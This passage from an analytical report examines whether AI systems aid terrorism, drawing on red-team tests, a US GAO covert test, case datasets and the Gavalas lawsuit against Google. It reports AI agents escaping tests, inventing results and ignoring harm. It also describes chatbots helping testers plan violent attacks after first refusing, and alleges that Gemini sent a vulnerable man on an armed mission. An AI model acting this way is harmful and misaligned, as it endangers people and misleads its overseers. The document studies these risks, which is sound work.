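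Severe incidents also seem to be rare. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by the leading companies' agents, including escapes from tests and invented results. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found no other case as severe as its four. AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 is much higher, but it comes from one difficult test with the filters off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

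The argument that these abilities would serve any goal is convincing when an agent is following orders and its work is entirely digital. A group that wanted to disrupt computer systems for a political cause would need roughly what the spies had: an agent to do most of the work and a few skilled people to check it. Models have improved since 2025, so their work probably needs less checking now. For violence against people, the same agent could help with the parts of a plan that involve computers, but someone would still have to do the rest.

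The doubts are stronger for an AI system acting independently. People set every goal in these cases, and the agents went wrong in how they pursued them. The agents ignored harm to get results, which is dangerous, but they showed no sign of trying to cause fear or advance a cause. Their work also had no purpose once the test ended, whereas an independent plotter would have to keep going without a task set by someone else.

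None of the attacks on live systems tested whether an agent would knowingly help to injure people. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have caused more severe harm in other circumstances. The trapped-executive scenario addressed that question, but only with 2025 models, an invented victim and a single decision. OpenAI says that Astra acts more safely than Sol when asked, as an agent, to help plan a violent attack, which is encouraging about Astra's disposition but not about its ability.

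## Chatbots in attack planning by people

In published cases of people using AI to plan violence, someone who already wanted to cause harm has usually asked the system for advice. Researchers have studied what chatbots contribute by posing as attackers and by collecting records of real attacks and plots.

### Tests by researchers posing as attackers

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports the results of what the London non-profit calls the first test built specifically for terrorist misuse of AI. The organisation sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 models and judged that around a third of the replies gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. Another 15% of replies opened with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway. Refusal rates ranged from about a third to about 80%, depending on the subject.

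Two of the 27 models were open-weight models with their safety controls removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests and all compliance counts as usable help, leaving these two out lowers the average from 33% to about 28%, so the other 25 models account for most of the result.

Refusal rates alone can be misleading. LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports safety scores from Tech Against Terrorism's tests of 98 out of 100 for Claude, 90 for Gemini, 86 for ChatGPT and 83 for Grok. Yet ChatGPT fully refused only 48% of requests, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news aggregator's account of a British public inquiry. ChatGPT could still score 86 because the score also reflects how serious the help was, and many of its other replies presumably contained little useful information. The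 ranking isn't quite fair, since Tech Against Terrorism tested a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer versions of the others.

LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a second edition of the test covered 162 models and 627 questions. Only two of the 134 ranked models passed, both from Anthropic, and 24 models gave a complete answer even to a user who openly declared a terrorist purpose. Three in five models answered questions about planning a mass-casualty attack. But this figure gives every model equal weight, however many people use it, and the worst results came from open-weight models without their safeguards, so someone using a popular chatbot may be much less likely to get help.

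The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots in late 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, and eight of the chatbots would help plan violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. On average, the chatbots enabled violence in about three-quarters of cases and discouraged it in 12%, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*.

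This is more than double Tech Against Terrorism's figure of a third, but the two tests used different chatbots, user personas and standards for what counts as help. Tech Against Terrorism asked each question once, in English, and covered only 26 of the 151 uses it had identified. It calls its result a conservative floor, which is reasonable for persistent users.

The test could also overstate the danger, because it rated only the text of the replies and nobody tried to use them. Tech Against Terrorism calls a reply "uplift" if it contains more than a web search finds, but such a reply can still leave a person unable to do anything new.

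### A covert test by the US government

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, went further in checking the answers. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* describes the GAO's report, dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November. Investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring, randomly assigning two to a scenario meant to kill many people and two to one meant to cause economic damage. The GAO did not disclose the prompts or which chatbot produced which result.

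All four chatbots refused some requests, but GAO got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. Both chatbots in the mass-casualty scenario refused at first but "eventually generated the requested information", according to the GAO report quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. One company suspended an investigator's account, only after the testing had ended.

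GAO then checked the plans through its own research, site visits and conversations with experts, and called them "largely viable". FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that experts confirmed important technical details would have worked. But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* lists several mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date that didn't match the intended event. The chatbots seem to have done better on general technical knowledge than on details of a particular place and day. An AI system working alone might never discover such mistakes, which a person can correct by visiting the place.

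GAO did not test every instruction, and it stresses that it judged whether the information could assist planning, not whether an attack would succeed. It is also hard to know how much of the planning the chatbots did, because the investigators assembled the plans themselves from the chatbots' replies, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. The plans therefore show what capable professionals could produce with a chatbot while supplying the persistence and much of the judgement themselves.

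OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and, according to FedScoop, said that three fell short of its policies. A failure rate under 1% isn't very reassuring if the few bad replies contain what the user was missing. OpenAI also reran the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which refused the ones that had led to those three replies. Nobody outside the company has verified this comparison.

Both GAO and Tech Against Terrorism mainly tested safeguards, so a model that could write an excellent plan but always refuses could do better in their tests than a far less capable model that answers everything. GAO's checks provide some evidence of ability, because experts found that parts of the answers were right. But Anthropic objected that there was no comparison with what people could do without AI, and GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful. Cybernews' *Government investigators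 got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that the work would normally take weeks or months. GAO did not measure this and, according to IBTimes UK, considered any speed advantage outside the scope of its investigation.

### Counting real cases

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's dataset of cases up to September 2026 contains six completed attacks and six foiled plots. These 12 incidents involved 15 people, so at least nine of them had only one listed person.

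The Southport Inquiry heard about a much longer list in November 2026. Britain set up this public inquiry after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, and its second stage concerns people fixated on violence. According to Head Topics, the list contained over 30 cases involving 11 AI models, and the attacks caused more than 70 deaths.

Tech Against Terrorism had published almost identical figures in July, and its executive director, Adam Hadley, gave evidence to the inquiry, so the list is probably its own rather than an independent count from the hearing. The wording in Head Topics is also stronger. It reports that AI "directly assisted" attackers and that this resulted in the deaths, whereas Tech Against Terrorism had described the cases as "linked to" the deaths.

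The two totals probably differ mainly because the lists have different scopes. Tech Against Terrorism counts violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism, so its list can include a school attack without a political aim, which a dataset limited to terrorism would leave out. Compilers also have to decide what kind of help counts and how good the evidence must be. These decisions are difficult in some of the best-known cases. The table draws on descriptions by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, and on The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026).

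| Case | Why lists might treat it differently |
|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | The man had discussed his plan with a chatbot he regarded as a girlfriend; his conviction was for treason, not terrorism |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | The only person who died was the man himself, by suicide |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | A 16-year-old attacked pupils at a school; he had used AI for a manifesto as well as for preparation |
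| New York, June 2025 | The suspect said after his arrest that he had "used AI" |
| Delhi, November 2025 | One member of a group had used ChatGPT, but also YouTube |

The number of deaths depends even more on these choices than the number of cases does. The Delhi attack killed at least a dozen people, about a sixth of Tech Against Terrorism's total. Counting all of those deaths as linked to AI is loosely accurate, but it doesn't distinguish between a chatbot that was essential to the attack and one that saved someone a few minutes.

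Both lists probably miss many cases. Investigators learn that a suspect used a chatbot only if they find the conversations, the suspect mentions them or the company reports them. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told the inquiry that the company made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 over what it considered credible and imminent attack planning. That is several times as many as the cases in either list. But without knowing what the police found, we can't tell how many of these people would have attacked anyone.

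OpenAI's threshold for referring users to the police can also be too high. In June 2025 the company suspended a former student's account over violent content but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. She later killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. Fishman told the inquiry that the company has since improved its process. The case is evidence about whether companies can detect danger, but it does not show whether the chatbot made the attack easier.

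### Why cases can't measure uplift

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, describe growth in the number of plots and attacks involving AI. This number would grow even if chatbots were useless to attackers, because more people now use chatbots for everything. Suppose 200 people plot an attack each year, and one in ten succeeds whether or not they use a chatbot. As more of them used chatbots, the number of cases involving AI would rise, but the number of successful attacks would stay at 20.

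| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters who use a chatbot | 120 | 180 |
| Plotters who do not | 80 | 20 |
| Attacks by chatbot users | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks by the others | 8 | 2 |
| All attacks | 20 | 20 |

The number of attacks on a list of AI cases would rise by half, from 12 to 18, even though the total number of attacks stayed the same. Fishman similarly told the inquiry that he was not surprised by the many cases involving ChatGPT, because it is by far the most widely used chatbot.

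To measure uplift, researchers need to know how similar people do without AI. Older plots don't provide a reliable comparison. Half of the 12 incidents in the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's dataset were completed attacks, while 25 of the 121 American jihadist plots that START studied (about 21%) succeeded at least partly. This difference may not reflect an effect of AI, because six out of 12 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 21% to 79%, and the two sets cover different countries, years and ideologies.

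The way cases get onto the list is a more serious problem. After a completed attack, police examine the attacker's devices thoroughly and journalists report the findings. Arrests made early in a plot get much less attention, and any chatbot use may never become public. The dataset could therefore overrepresent successful plots even if AI had no effect on success.

Comparing success rates can also understate how much chatbots increase attacks. Suppose 100 people would attempt an attack without AI and 20 would succeed. Chatbots then encourage 100 less capable people to try as well, and ten of them succeed. AI appears to hinder plotters because the success rate falls from 20% to 15%, but the number of successful attacks rises from 20 to 30. Even an ideal comparison among people who attempted an attack would miss this increase.

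A better study would take all known plots in a country over several years and check each one for AI use in the same way. It could then compare plotters who used AI with plotters who didn't but had similar skills, resources and aims. The comparison would still be imperfect because people choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who do may be younger, more isolated or better with computers. The novice laboratory trial avoided this problem by assigning access at random, but it only tested skills and didn't study plots.

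GNET concludes that it is difficult to determine what specific difference generative AI made in the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and New York cases. This modest claim seems right. The cases show that some people planning violence consult chatbots and that some of those people go on to attack, but they are much weaker evidence of how many attacks would not have happened without chatbots.

### The Gavalas lawsuit

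Jonathan Gavalas's family describes a case closer to an AI system directing a person. Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after weeks of conversations with Gemini. His father sued Google in a US federal court in March 2026. The family claims that the chatbot drew Gavalas into the delusion that it was conscious and in love with him, and gave him missions in the real world. It allegedly sent him out armed on one of these missions to stage a violent incident. The incident did not happen because the vehicle the chatbot had told him to expect never came. The family also blames the chatbot for his suicide.

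Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm. It said the chatbot had made clear that it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. Google also acknowledged that its models are not perfect.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and continue a dangerous fiction in the next. But a legal complaint presents the parts of a conversation that support one side, and isolated messages don't show who introduced an idea or how the story developed. The family would also have to show that the chatbot caused his actions. Someone who is becoming delusional may read commands into many things, including television programmes and strangers' remarks, although a chatbot differs in that it replies.

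If the family's account is accurate, the case is strong evidence that a chatbot can get a vulnerable person to take serious risks, an effect far beyond the changes of opinion and small donations that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. It would be weaker evidence that a chatbot can direct an attack. The alleged mission depended on a vehicle that never arrived, so whatever plan there was no longer matched reality. Much of the persistence also came from Gavalas, who kept returning to the conversation.

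It is unclear whether the chatbot was pursuing any goal. Shanahan and his colleagues would probably say it was playing a character in a story that it and the user were developing. A researcher could investigate this by changing the conversations and rerunning them, for example by having the user report that the mission was complete, to see whether the chatbot would stop urging him on. The violence in the family's account is also part of a private delusion with no obvious political cause, so it would not count as terrorism under most definitions, though the person at risk may be in just as much danger.

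### What analysts expect

Analysts disagree about how much chatbots have changed what terrorists can do. Sceptics argue that chatbots have so far mostly saved people time, because much of what an attacker wants to know was already on ordinary websites and a chatbot finds and summarises it faster. A chatbot can also make up an answer, and the company that runs it may report the conversation. Most groups prefer familiar methods they trust, so better research into difficult ones may not change what they do.

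This view is fairly convincing for organised groups, which have experienced members and can usually find information by other means, but less so for people who act alone. If discouragement ends many of their plots, as Schuurman and colleagues' argument suggests, saving time could matter a great deal, because someone who would have given up after a frustrating week may continue if a chatbot answers within a minute. The number of attacks could then rise even if chatbots provided only information that was already public.

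Klempner (2026) takes a more worried view in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, an article for GNET. He argues that a lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation, and reports warnings that the most advanced models are beginning to give would-be attackers the expertise they lack. The historical claim fits the record of Aum Shinrikyo, but it fits simple attacks less well, because these need little expertise and are still rare. Whether AI can provide the missing expertise also depends on how much of it is practical skill, which GAO's experts could not assess by reading a plan.

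AI might also affect terrorism in ways that a list of cases would not show. In *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, Wells (2024) argues that analysts should consider AI's wider effects on society, such as large job losses and much less reliable information, which could make people more receptive to extremist ideas. These effects would be hard to trace to any one chatbot, and they could influence an attacker who had never used AI.

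Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, look further ahead. Their paper examines how smaller wars could contribute to catastrophes, including terrorism on a very large scale. They divide the danger into three parts:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

The attempt rate is how often people try to carry out an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. Expected harm is the product of the three, so moderate increases can compound. If AI raised both the attempt rate and the success rate by 20%, expected harm would rise by 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), even if severity stayed the same.

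Kempkey and colleagues judge it "likely or probable" that AI-assisted planning and capable agents will raise the first two, which means a probability of roughly 55% to 75% on the British intelligence scale they use. They call an increase in severity only a "realistic possibility", or roughly 40% to 50%, because the physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. These judgements don't cover how large any increase would be, and they assume that violent groups will get access to sufficiently capable systems.

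They have moderate confidence in this part of their analysis. The documented plots give them some evidence about chatbot advice, but they acknowledge that their expectations about agents are projections. They also think that conflict zones can supply tacit knowledge of how to use a capability under real conditions, which openly available AI cannot. This agrees with Kenney's finding that militants learned mostly from other militants.

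GAO's Kevin Walsh, who helped lead its test, also distinguishes advice from action. He told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the shop for its user. He compared it to a travel agent that can plan a holiday, and said an AI agent might one day be able to book it too. According to The National, Tech Against Terrorism also worries that agents could compound the failures it found in single replies, but the group's test did not include agents carrying out tasks. In all five cases in the table, a person still had to act.
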